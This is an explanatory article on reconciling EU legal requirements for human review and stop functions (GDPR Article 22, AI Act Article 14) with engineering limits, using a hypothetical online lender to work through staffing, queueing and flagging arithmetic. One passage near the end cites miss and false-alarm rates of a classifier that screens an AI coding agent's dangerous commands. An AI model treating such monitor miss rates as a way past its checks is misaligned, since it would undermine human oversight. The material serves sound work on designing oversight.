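# Settling conflicts between engineering limits and legal requirements for human review of automated decisions at design time

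## What human review requirements ask for and how they clash with engineering limits

Human review requirements are legal rules that give people a role in decisions that software makes about other people. If a bank's software refuses a loan or a welfare agency's software cuts a benefit, these rules require that a person be able to review the outcome and change it, or stop the software. In the European Union, the two main rules are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and Article 14 of the AI Act. Organisations automate decisions largely because software is faster and cheaper than staff, so a rule that brings staff back conflicts with the reason for building the system.

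The conflict usually takes one of two forms. Engineers say that nobody could review decisions at the volume the system will handle. Regulators, or company lawyers anticipating their objections, say that the kill switch, a function that halts a system or cancels its pending actions, would act too slowly to prevent much harm. Both are quantitative claims of fact that a company can test at design time, the period before launch when it can still change the system's decision steps and safeguards.

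A hypothetical lender offers credit at the checkout of online shops, and its software makes one credit decision for each purchase. In this example, which uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, the software approves 900,000 purchases a day and refuses 100,000, for a total of one million decisions. Averaged over 24 hours, that is between eleven and twelve decisions a second, including a little over one refusal.

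### Gates and switches

People often use "human in the loop" both for a requirement that a person examine each decision and for a requirement that a person be able to intervene and stop the system. The first means the lender's staff must open a million files a day, while under the second they may open none on a quiet day, provided that someone is watching, knows what a fault looks like and has the means to act.

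*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop" by the human's causal role. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without a human contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop when the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them, or intervene in the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. Examples include a kill switch and a button that reverses a single refusal.

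A single step on an older scale of automation levels can determine whether a human reviews a decision before it takes effect. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless a human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the lender's reviewer goes to lunch and nobody covers the desk, refusals wait for approval at level 5, but at level 6 they all go out once the veto period ends.

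A gate does not guarantee protection, because a mandatory sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on everything without checking is still fully in the loop in the causal sense. Baum and Laux argue that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They treat the causal position as typically necessary for proper oversight but never sufficient, because the person also needs information, authority and the capacity to act.

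Baum and Laux also distinguish three ways of being on the loop by timing. An analyst at the lender who watches the refusal rate live and can step in is a synchronous overseer. One who audits last week's log and has the model adjusted is asynchronous, since the correction affects only future decisions. A manager who sets limits in advance, such as a maximum loan size for automated approval, and revises them with experience exercises anticipatory control. Baum and Laux's own example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, although a person can adjust its thresholds beforehand. If the lender held its refusals for an hour so that staff could check them before release, the check would still count as synchronous despite the delay, because it would come before the refusals took effect.

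One arrangement that matters a great deal to lenders fits this scheme badly. An applicant contests a refusal, and a person looks at the file and reverses the decision. The person's role is corrective, since the system issued the refusal without human involvement. But the intervention comes too late to be synchronous, and it isn't asynchronous control either, because it corrects an individual decision rather than the system. In what follows, "human review" means that a person examines an individual automated decision and can change it, before or after it takes effect, so the term includes this case. "Human oversight" is broader and means all the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can intervene, including human review and the kill switch.

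### What the two EU provisions are for

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union described the article's purpose as protecting individuals against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions, that applies whether or not the individual invokes it. Because the article protects individuals, a wrong refusal matters to the applicant even if the lender decided the other 99,999 applications correctly that day.

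Article 14 of the AI Act is concerned with the running system and everyone it affects. It applies to high-risk systems, which the Act subjects to stricter duties because of what people use them for. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge during use. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system, override its output and interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm. That state takes some thought to define for a lender, because a halted system that turns every shopper away still affects them.

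Baum and Laux read Article 22 as requiring, on its face, a gate, and Article 14 as requiring a switch that works. Their reading is useful, though Article 22's exceptions can replace the gate with a right to human intervention on request. It also makes a more pessimistic diagnosis much less convincing. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) analyse over 40 regulatory documents and describe a "paradox" in which oversight duties may be incompatible with AI systems that pursue goals independently. They observe that autonomy also makes a system more likely to count as high-risk, so the systems least suited to human oversight may attract the most of it.

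This paradox seems too strong as a statement about Article 14. A system can run by itself all day and still have a working stop switch, and only a requirement for human approval of every action directly contradicts autonomy. The remaining concern is a practical one about speed, because a switch doesn't help if nobody can reach it in time.

Article 22 may still change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

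### Why both laws reach the lender

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory text, gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of the decisions that Article 22 covers. This closely matches what the lender's product does. The recital mentions no minimum amount, so the lender would be taking a risk if it designed its system on the assumption that refusing to spread the price of a pair of shoes over three months is too minor to count as significant. Approvals may be covered too, since an approval creates a debt, which is a legal effect.

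Adding a person at the end of the process may not take the lender out of Article 22 either. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its business partners made the lending decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, however, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved two separate companies, so it does not directly settle what happens when one company both scores and decides, but it suggests that a court will ask how much the human step changes.

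Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place this use under access to essential private services. The lender's credit model clearly falls under point 5(b), but a separate fraud check running alongside it probably would not. The high-risk duties now start later than planned, and McCann FitzGerald advises firms to use the extra time to prepare.

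The laws also assign the lender roles. It is the deployer because it uses the AI system, and the controller because it decides why and how to process applicants' personal data. If it built the system and put it into service, it is also the provider. If it bought the system, the provider is another company, and the people who could add a stop function may not work for the lender.

### The volume dispute and the speed dispute

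The lender's engineers will say that reviewing every transaction is infeasible, and a paper from the EU institutions' own data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives them some support. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which covers human oversight, says that real-time oversight of every decision is often "impractical or resource-intensive" in high-volume settings. It describes sampling as an alternative, in which staff check a representative subset of the decisions. But the paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so a company cannot cite it to a regulator as permission.

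The EDPS also points out weaknesses in sampling. Staff review decisions after they have taken effect, and people whose files are not drawn may live with an unnoticed error. The lender can learn a great deal about its system from a good sample, but this does nothing for a shopper whose file is not in the sample. Sampling therefore serves the purpose of Article 14 much better than that of Article 22, and colleagues who disagree about whether it is "enough" may have different articles in mind.

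"Infeasible" is ambiguous too. The engineers might mean that no number of reviewers could do the work, that the reviewers would cost more than the product earns, or that shoppers would not wait. They might also be assuming that all one million decisions need a gate, when the legal duty could be narrower. Their claim may be true in only some of these senses.

In the dispute over speed, the lender presents a button that halts the system at once, and a regulator may object that what matters is the full stopping time. This runs from the start of a fault to the halt, including the time to detect the fault and decide what to do. The exposure is the harm that can build up during that time. At the lender's volume, about 700 more decisions go through each minute. Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

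The button alone does not ensure effective oversight, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. An Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel, responsible for overseeing the vehicle. According to the EDPS, investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber's design did too little to detect and counter such distraction. The lender's night-shift analyst handles credit decisions, which are very different from driving, but is in a similar position, watching a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong and responsible for noticing when something does.

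Both disputes arise because people are slower than machines. Engineers cite this as a reason to leave people out of individual decisions, and regulators cite it as a reason to doubt that people could stop the system in time. A company that argues in one meeting that people are too slow to review decisions, and in the next that a person will stop the system, should expect someone to notice that the first claim undermines the second.

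### Why the disputes surface before launch

Article 14 brings the argument forward by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market or into service. Someone therefore has to write down who will watch the system, what they will see and what they can do. That document is often the first to contain both the engineers' volume figures and the lawyers' reading of the statute. The EDPS likewise wants organisations to secure compliance from the earliest stages of policy and system design, before they add human review as a safeguard.

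Suppose the lender discovers the problem after thirty days of operation. By then it has issued three million refusals, and if the review arrangement was defective, any of them may need a second look. That will be hard if the software kept no record of the reasons for its decisions. If the software also has no way to hold a decision back, engineers must add one to a live checkout by rebuilding it. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so the absence of complaints during those thirty days would be no defence.

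Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support each received. Advisors had the authority to override the classification, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The screens also made it hard to judge whether a classification suited the person. An organisation can settle workload, screen design and override rules before launch, with some meetings and a prototype.

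The SCHUFA case shows how long a legal question can stay open once a product is in use. The applicant complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Even then, the Court left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. The Court noted that if it did not, SCHUFA would be operating without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition. The argument for settling disputes early rests more on this order of events than on measured savings, since the case does not show what late discovery costs. The argument is strong for a system that adds 100,000 refusals a day while the legal question stays open.

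### The parties

Four groups inside the lender take part, and each knows something the others do not. Engineering knows how long each step takes and which decisions the software can hold or reverse. The legal department knows which duties are firm and which leave room for judgement. Compliance must later prove that the lender did what it promised, so it needs reviews to leave a record. The business side answers for revenue, which pays for the reviewers and falls when shoppers give up while waiting for a review. The regulator is outside the company and may not see the design until long after the four groups have settled it.

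The people the system makes decisions about are usually absent, although Article 22 exists to protect them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, tells them that the safeguards may include a right to human intervention. An applicant who reads it might expect a reviewer who takes her side.

Research that the EDPS describes gives some reason to doubt that human review prevents unfair decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit lending. Some worked with AI recommendations and some without. Of the two AI systems used, only one was designed to mitigate bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests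 ahead of fairness. The EDPS recommends involving affected people in the design. If the lender does not involve them, someone in legal or compliance will have to argue their case while working for the lender, which wants to launch the system.

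## Which legal requirements are fixed and which are proportionate

The lender should read the relevant rule before working out how many reviewers it would need. Being unable to comply at its volume of decisions would excuse it from some legal duties, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. The effect usually depends on a few words in the rule that are easy to miss.

Provisions on reviewing and stopping automated decisions come in three kinds. A fixed rule requires a particular act or result and makes no allowance for difficulty. A proportionate standard requires measures that suit the risk and the circumstances, so two companies can comply with the same provision in different ways. A conditional rule applies only where compliance is feasible, or often "technically feasible". Article 14 of the AI Act contains all three kinds, so it can't be classed as strict or flexible as a whole.

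### The qualifying words in Article 14

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. What counts as effective is debatable, but the paragraph has no exception for a system that nobody can oversee.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the flexibility starts in paragraph 3, which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The lender can argue for lighter oversight because wrongly refusing credit for a pair of shoes does less harm than wrongly refusing a mortgage. But its software decides with full autonomy and could repeat one fault across a million decisions in a day, which supports stricter oversight. Cost is not one of the listed factors. A company could try to fit it under "context of use", but that phrase more naturally refers to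 where the system operates and whom it affects than to what its owner can afford.

The history of the text supports a flexible reading up to a point. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), which analyses the provisional text of early 2024, traces the idea of proportionality through the EU's earlier policy papers. The expert group that advised the Commission treated human oversight as one safeguard among several, so intensive testing might make up for weak supervision. In the Commission's 2020 White Paper, possible forms of oversight included a human check before an output takes effect, a later human review that can revise the output, and a built-in limit at which the system hands the decision to a person.

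All of this helps a lender that would rather review some refusals afterwards than every decision beforehand. However, Griesel and Matschak caution that Article 14 applies only to systems that the law already classes as high-risk, which limits how far the lender can argue for light measures.

Engineers are most likely to quote "when technically feasible", and to read too much into it. Under paragraph 3, the provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The phrase appears only in the description of built-in measures. Suppose the lender bought its software, and the vendor reports that it can't build in a way to pause refusals. The vendor must then identify something the lender's staff can do instead, such as disconnecting the model from the checkout and putting applications on a waiting list. If no measure of either type would work,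 the system breaches paragraph 1, which requires that people can effectively oversee it.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". The lender's software therefore needs a function for reversing a single refusal, even though Article 14 does not require staff to look at every refusal.

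The last item on the list is the power to intervene or to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The lender could probably meet this requirement with a command that sends all new applications to a queue, provided that the command halts the system in a safe state. A rule that automatically stops the system when the refusal rate jumps is a useful addition, but such a rule shouldn't be the only way to stop it, because the paragraph describes powers that natural persons must have.

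EU trading rules require firms to be able to cancel unexecuted orders immediately. Article 14 sets no such time limit, so a regulator who finds the lender's stop too slow has to argue from the words "effectively", "commensurate" and "proportionate", and the lender has to answer with evidence about harm.

### Two-person verification

Paragraph 5 leaves much less room for interpretation. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by, for instance, comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Two people are required even when the risk is small or staff are short. If a system produces 10,000 matches a day and the staff can verify only 500, the deployer may act on at most 500.

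Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces beside the article, explains the two-person rule on the grounds that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. Under the recital, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic entries in the system's logs can be enough to record their checks. The recital adds that the requirement "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays". This applies to how the two people do the checking and doesn't support using only one person, since a recital explains a provision and cannot override it.

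The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself because it thinks double-checking takes too long. The European Commission's short summary above the article omits this legal condition, and the Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

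None of this applies to the lender, even if it asks applicants for a selfie, because matching one face to one identity document is verification rather than remote identification. Baum and Laux would call the paragraph a gate, and it is still useful for comparison because it shows how explicit the legislators were when they wanted one in the AI Act.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person unless the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must give the person "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable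 safeguards.

The lender's volume can help it show that automated decisions are "necessary". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without an automated first sift. The lender could similarly argue that nobody can read a million files a day while shoppers wait at the checkout. If it succeeds, it may use the contract exception, which gives people a right to human intervention. So by arguing infeasibility, the lender can at most replace human review before every decision with a duty to review the decisions that people contest.

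That remaining duty does not mention feasibility or cost. The lender must take "suitable measures", so it has some choice of forms, channels and staffing, but the words "at least" set a minimum. A lender that answers contested refusals with an automated message has not met that minimum, whatever a human answer would have cost.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice set out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include SCHUFA's scores, so a company can no longer avoid the article by leaving the last step to another company.

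The Court's main reason was that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for the logic behind her score, but the bank would not have it. SCHUFA would have it but would not owe her an explanation, because it would not formally have made a decision.

The same reasoning makes it risky for the lender to rely on separating its scoring team from its approvals team, because a court may still treat the score as the decision. However, the judgment sets no threshold. SCHUFA's case involved near-automatic refusals, so it does not settle how a court would treat a lender whose staff depart from the score one time in five. The Court was firmer on national law. A member state that authorises automated decisions must still respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on lawful processing, so it cannot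 simply set the prohibition aside.

The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), the proposal would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and adds a clarification in a recital. In the Council's revised draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the clarification is that a controller may use the contract exception even if a human could also have taken the decision.

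At present, an opponent can argue that the lender doesn't need to automate, since a person could decide the same application more slowly. With the clarification, the lender would no longer have to show that human decisions were impossible to justify automating, but it would still have to provide human intervention to people who contest the result.

Neither document is law, and the member states' negotiating position of October 2026 has superseded both. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the GDPR changes in that position and lists none to the rules on automated decisions. As of December 2026, the lender should design for Article 22 as it has applied since 2018.

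The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, also applies to EU lenders from 20 November 2026, through national laws. It gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. Because the wording is "involves" rather than "solely", adding a person to the process does not remove the right.

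### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new provisions, which came into force in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". For most personal data, the Act drops the general prohibition on such decisions, so a British lender no longer needs to prove contractual necessity or obtain explicit consent before it automates. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards have stayed fixed, so the controller must still inform people about significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Council's draft recital would also make it easier to start automating while keeping the duty to review afterwards, though by a different route.

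California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, which include lending, must comply by 1 January 2027. Consumers can generally opt out of the automated process, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can interpret the system's output and has the authority to overturn the decision. A lender can therefore choose between a separate process for those who opt out and an appeal for those who object to the result on the basis of cost, but it must offer one of them whatever the cost. For many lenders, much of their data will fall outside these rules, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already covers.

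Colorado's AI Act contains the clearest example of a conditional rule. As passed in 2024, the Act lets consumers appeal adverse decisions by high-risk systems, and the appeal must allow for human review "if technically feasible". Lawmakers have since reopened the Act, first postponing it from February to 30 June 2026. The phrase is quoted here as an example of drafting and may not reflect Colorado law in December 2026, so a lender should check the wording in force before relying on it.

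Even as first drafted, the condition excuses less than it seems to. To review an appeal, a person opens the file and reconsiders the decision, which is seldom technically difficult. It becomes difficult if the software kept no usable record of the application, but the lender chose what the software would record, and a court may be reluctant to excuse a company for a difficulty it created.

### Three meanings of "infeasible"

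An engineer who calls human review infeasible may mean that it is impossible, that it cannot be done well enough, or that it costs too much. These claims need different evidence, and the law treats them differently.

Human review is impossible if no number of people, however well equipped, could do it. If the checkout must answer within two seconds, nobody can read an application in that time, and hiring more staff won't help. But this claim depends on the two-second limit, which the business side chose. Many claims of impossibility depend on a similar assumption that someone could change at design time.

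The problem is quality if people could complete the steps of a review but could not review the decisions properly. For example, a reviewer who has twenty seconds for each refusal can click "confirm" all day without examining anything. The problem is cost if enough trained reviewers could do the work properly, but their wages would exceed what the product earns.

None of the three excuses a breach of a fixed rule such as two-person verification. The legal principle that nobody has to do the impossible does not apply here, because the rule prohibits acting on unverified matches, and a company can always comply with a prohibition by not acting. The same goes for the prohibition in Article 22. A lender that cannot offer human intervention can comply by not making solely automated decisions under the contract or consent exception. This may end the product in its planned form, but the law does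 not treat that commercial loss as impossibility.

Under a proportionate standard, the quality argument is the strongest of the three. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight. If reviewing every decision would lead reviewers to confirm thousands of decisions without really examining them, the lender can argue that fewer, more careful reviews and a reliable way to stop the system would be more effective. The lender can also reject a measure that is truly impossible, but must then find another.

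Cost counts for less. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't mention it, but it can enter through "proportionate" in paragraph 4, because judging proportionality normally involves comparing a burden with its benefit. Article 25(1) of the GDPR, on data protection by design, explicitly lists "the cost of implementation" among the factors that a controller takes into account when choosing safeguards. The lender can therefore choose a cheaper way of providing human intervention but can't leave it out, because the safeguards have to meet the GDPR's requirements.

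Conditional rules, such as those that apply only where "technically feasible", most clearly excuse a failure to do the impossible. A budget shortfall is a weak excuse, because "technically feasible" refers to what engineers can build. Poor quality is a stronger excuse than lack of money but a weaker one than impossibility. For example, a stop function that works but loses half of the pending applications might fairly count as technically infeasible, at least until someone builds a better one.

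| Type of provision | Impossible | Impossible at acceptable quality | Too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: Article 14(5); Article 22's prohibition and right to human intervention | No excuse; the company must not automate in that way | No excuse; empty checks do not comply | No excuse |
| Proportionate standard: "commensurate" and "proportionate" in Article 14(3) and (4) | Justifies a different measure | Strong reason for a different measure | One consideration, weak by itself |
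| Conditional rule: built-in measures in Article 14(3)(a); Colorado's 2024 wording | Excuses that measure only | Arguable | Probably no excuse |

Legislators who want effort to count can say so in the text, as two recitals in the Council of the EU's May draft show. Under one, a developer should erase sensitive personal data that ends up in an AI model by accident. If erasure is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for instance because it would mean re-engineering the model, the developer must instead stop the model from disclosing the data or using it to produce outputs. It must also document its assessment. Under the other, researchers who cannot inform every person whose data they reuse must make the information public instead. Both recitals treat impossibility and excessive effort as separate grounds, and either ground leads to a substitute duty.

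A third passage in the same draft reports that the Court of Justice has called something "impossible in practice" because of the time, cost and labour involved. The Court was considering whether anyone was reasonably likely to identify a person from a set of data. Its prediction about what people would do doesn't release a controller from its own duty, though a company's lawyer might cite the passage to argue that a duty is impossible to meet because it is expensive.

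### Whose interpretation counts

Only the Court of Justice can settle what "commensurate" and "technically feasible" mean for the whole EU. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge this and state that they are not binding. They deal only with whether a system is high-risk, so the lender cannot look up the Commission's view of either term in them. The Commission plans other guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

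According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft, so the lender cannot avoid that classification by hiring reviewers. The draft also assesses connected systems as a whole where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so splitting the credit model into several smaller models would not help either. This resembles the SCHUFA judgment, although the draft lacks the authority of a judgment.

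Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guideline on human oversight with practical recommendations for use until the European standards are ready. The guideline is worth reading, but it is a weak basis for a legal defence because the agency expects to revise it as the standards and the Commission's guidelines develop.

The most detailed answers will probably come from prEN 18229-3, a technical standard on human oversight under the AI Act. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers much of what the lender's meetings would need to discuss. It lists clauses on the "reaction timeframe", overload, testing for automation bias and the transition to a safe state, as well as one titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

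That title appears in the part on risk management, directly after a clause on selecting and documenting measures, which suggests that a provider will have to record and justify a claim of infeasibility rather than cite the title as an exemption. The general categories of oversight are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A heading about preventing unreviewed outputs appears only in the part on remote biometric identification, so the headings, at least, follow the same division between fixed and flexible duties as Article 14. Another heading, "Limitations on residual risk", comes under measures that deployers carry out, which may mean that a provider can pass on to its customers only a limited amount of the risk left after all safeguards.

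The standard is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. A lender that buys its software will therefore encounter the standard mostly through its vendor's documents.

Compliance with the standard will be voluntary. Once the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a draft does not create this presumption. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that drafts can change before publication, while the Act's requirements are fixed. The paper works out from the Act what any standard would have to contain,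 and the lender can do the same. A design based on Article 14 will still be valid if a later version of the standard drops a clause.

### The postponed dates

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. They were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively, but an amending regulation postponed both dates. The Council adopted that regulation on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

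The lender's 2 December 2027 deadline applies only to the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR and the national rules under the Consumer Credit Directive already bind the lender. If it launches in the spring of 2027, it needs a working route to human intervention on the first day, although the formal duty to have a stop function under Article 14 of the AI Act begins some months later.

Waiting to design the stop function would still be risky. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a transitional rule exempts operators of systems that were in use before the high-risk duties began, unless they later make significant changes to the design. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original starting date, so the lender should check the amended Act for the date that now applies. A lender that launches before the cut-off without a proper stop and later rebuilds its checkout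 could bring the whole system under Article 14.

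## Testing the claim that reviewing every transaction is infeasible

When the lender's engineers say that nobody could review every transaction, they are making a claim about staffing, and three numbers are enough to start checking it:

reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

A reviewer with six productive hours a day, excluding breaks, training and meetings, has 360 minutes for reviews. Reviewing all one million daily decisions at two minutes each would take 1,000,000 × 2 ÷ 360, or about 5,556 reviewers. Two minutes is hardly long enough to reconsider an application, so ten minutes is a fairer allowance for a refusal. At that pace, reviewing the 100,000 daily refusals would take about 2,778 reviewers. If 2% of the refused shoppers contest the result, reviewing their 2,000 cases would take about 56.

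Few lenders would hire 5,556 people to review every retail purchase, so the engineers' objection to reviewing every transaction is reasonable. But reviewing only contested refusals would take about a hundredth as many people, and meeting minutes that record only "human review is infeasible" omit this difference.

These figures count the reviewers at work on a given day. The checkout is open all year, and a reviewer who works 220 days covers about 60% of those days, so filling 56 desks takes roughly 93 employees. The formula also leaves out the delay at the checkout, which hiring more reviewers can't remove.

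The same inputs give the cost of review if we assume that a productive hour costs the lender €40, including overheads. Reviewing every refusal would cost about €667,000 a day, or 67 cents for each purchase that the software decides. Reviewing only contested refusals would cost about €13,300 a day, or 1.3 cents a purchase. The business side can say whether the lender earns more than 67 cents on an average purchase. If it doesn't, the engineers' claim is that full review costs too much, which is a weaker legal argument than impossibility.

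The inputs are as open to doubt as the claim. Nobody knows the contest rate before launch, and if it is 5%, the lender needs 139 reviewers instead of 56. A sensible analysis would show a range and record who supplied each number.

### Why a fully occupied team falls behind

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, measures how busy a team is by its utilisation, λ/(cμ), where λ is the number of cases that arrive each day, c is the number of reviewers and μ is the number of cases each reviewer can finish in a day. At ten minutes a case and six hours of reviewing a day, μ is 36. If 2,000 cases arrive each day, 55 reviewers have a utilisation of 2,000 ÷ (55 × 36), or 1.01, and the backlog grows by 20 cases a day. With 56 reviewers, utilisation is 0.99, and the team can handle 16 more cases a day.

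The queue grows without limit when utilisation is above 1. It also does so at exactly 1, because cases arrive irregularly. On a quiet afternoon the reviewers run out of files, and if capacity only equals average arrivals, they have no spare time later to make up for the idle minutes. The queue will sometimes shrink, but it won't settle at a stable level over the months. In the simplest model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average number of cases waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. That gives 4 cases at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

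A large team sharing one queue copes better than a single reviewer at the same utilisation, so 56 people could manage in an ordinary week. But if five of them were ill for a day, 164 cases would be left over, and with spare capacity for only 16 cases a day, the team would need more than ten days to catch up. A team of 66, at 84% utilisation, would absorb the same absences with no backlog. If a fault doubled the refusals for one day and brought in 2,000 extra contests, the larger team would clear them in under six days, compared with 125 for the smaller one, so the lender should budget for 66 reviewers.

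Managers can keep the review queue short by shortening each review, but then the dashboard won't show that reviewers have too little time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about institutions that receive more AI-written submissions than they can check, gives the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of cases, L is the reviewer time each case needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, either some cases go unreviewed or each gets less attention than it needs. If the lender gave all 100,000 refusals to its 56 reviewers, each refusal would get twelve seconds.

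Naito cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours for each application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

### Reviewing fewer decisions

The lender's software can flag certain cases for human review, such as applications close to the approval threshold or with contradictory data. EU payment rules similarly exempt low-risk payments from extra authentication. In a case study of credit lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, which supports assigning reviewers to those cases. If the software flagged 5% of refusals, the lender would need 139 reviewers.

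Reviewing only flagged transactions gives no protection against errors that the flagging rule doesn't recognise. If a model reads a monthly income as an annual one, it will refuse the applicant with high confidence, and a rule that flags only low-confidence decisions won't flag the refusal.

Flagging rules also force a choice between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports rates for both from another field. The company built a filter to catch dangerous commands in Claude Code, its AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of whatever the first one flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, although the set of real dangerous actions had only 52 examples.

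If the lender's flag performed the same way on 100,000 sound refusals, the false alarms alone would occupy 237 reviewers at the first setting and 12 at the second. A manager under pressure to save money will prefer the second, which harms the applicants whose wrong refusals no longer reach a reviewer.

Review on request is the cheapest way to protect individuals, and it matches the right to human intervention that remains when the lender relies on the contract exception, but it depends on people asking. Suppose 1% of refusals, or 1,000 a day, are wrong. If those applicants contest at the general rate of 2%, reviewers see 20 of them. Even if they are five times as likely to contest, 900 wrong refusals a day go unreviewed. A low contest rate may mean that decisions are good, that the link is hard to find, or that people would rather pay with another card than argue. Because the lender's screen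 design affects the rate, the lender can't cite a low rate on its own as proof that applicants are satisfied.

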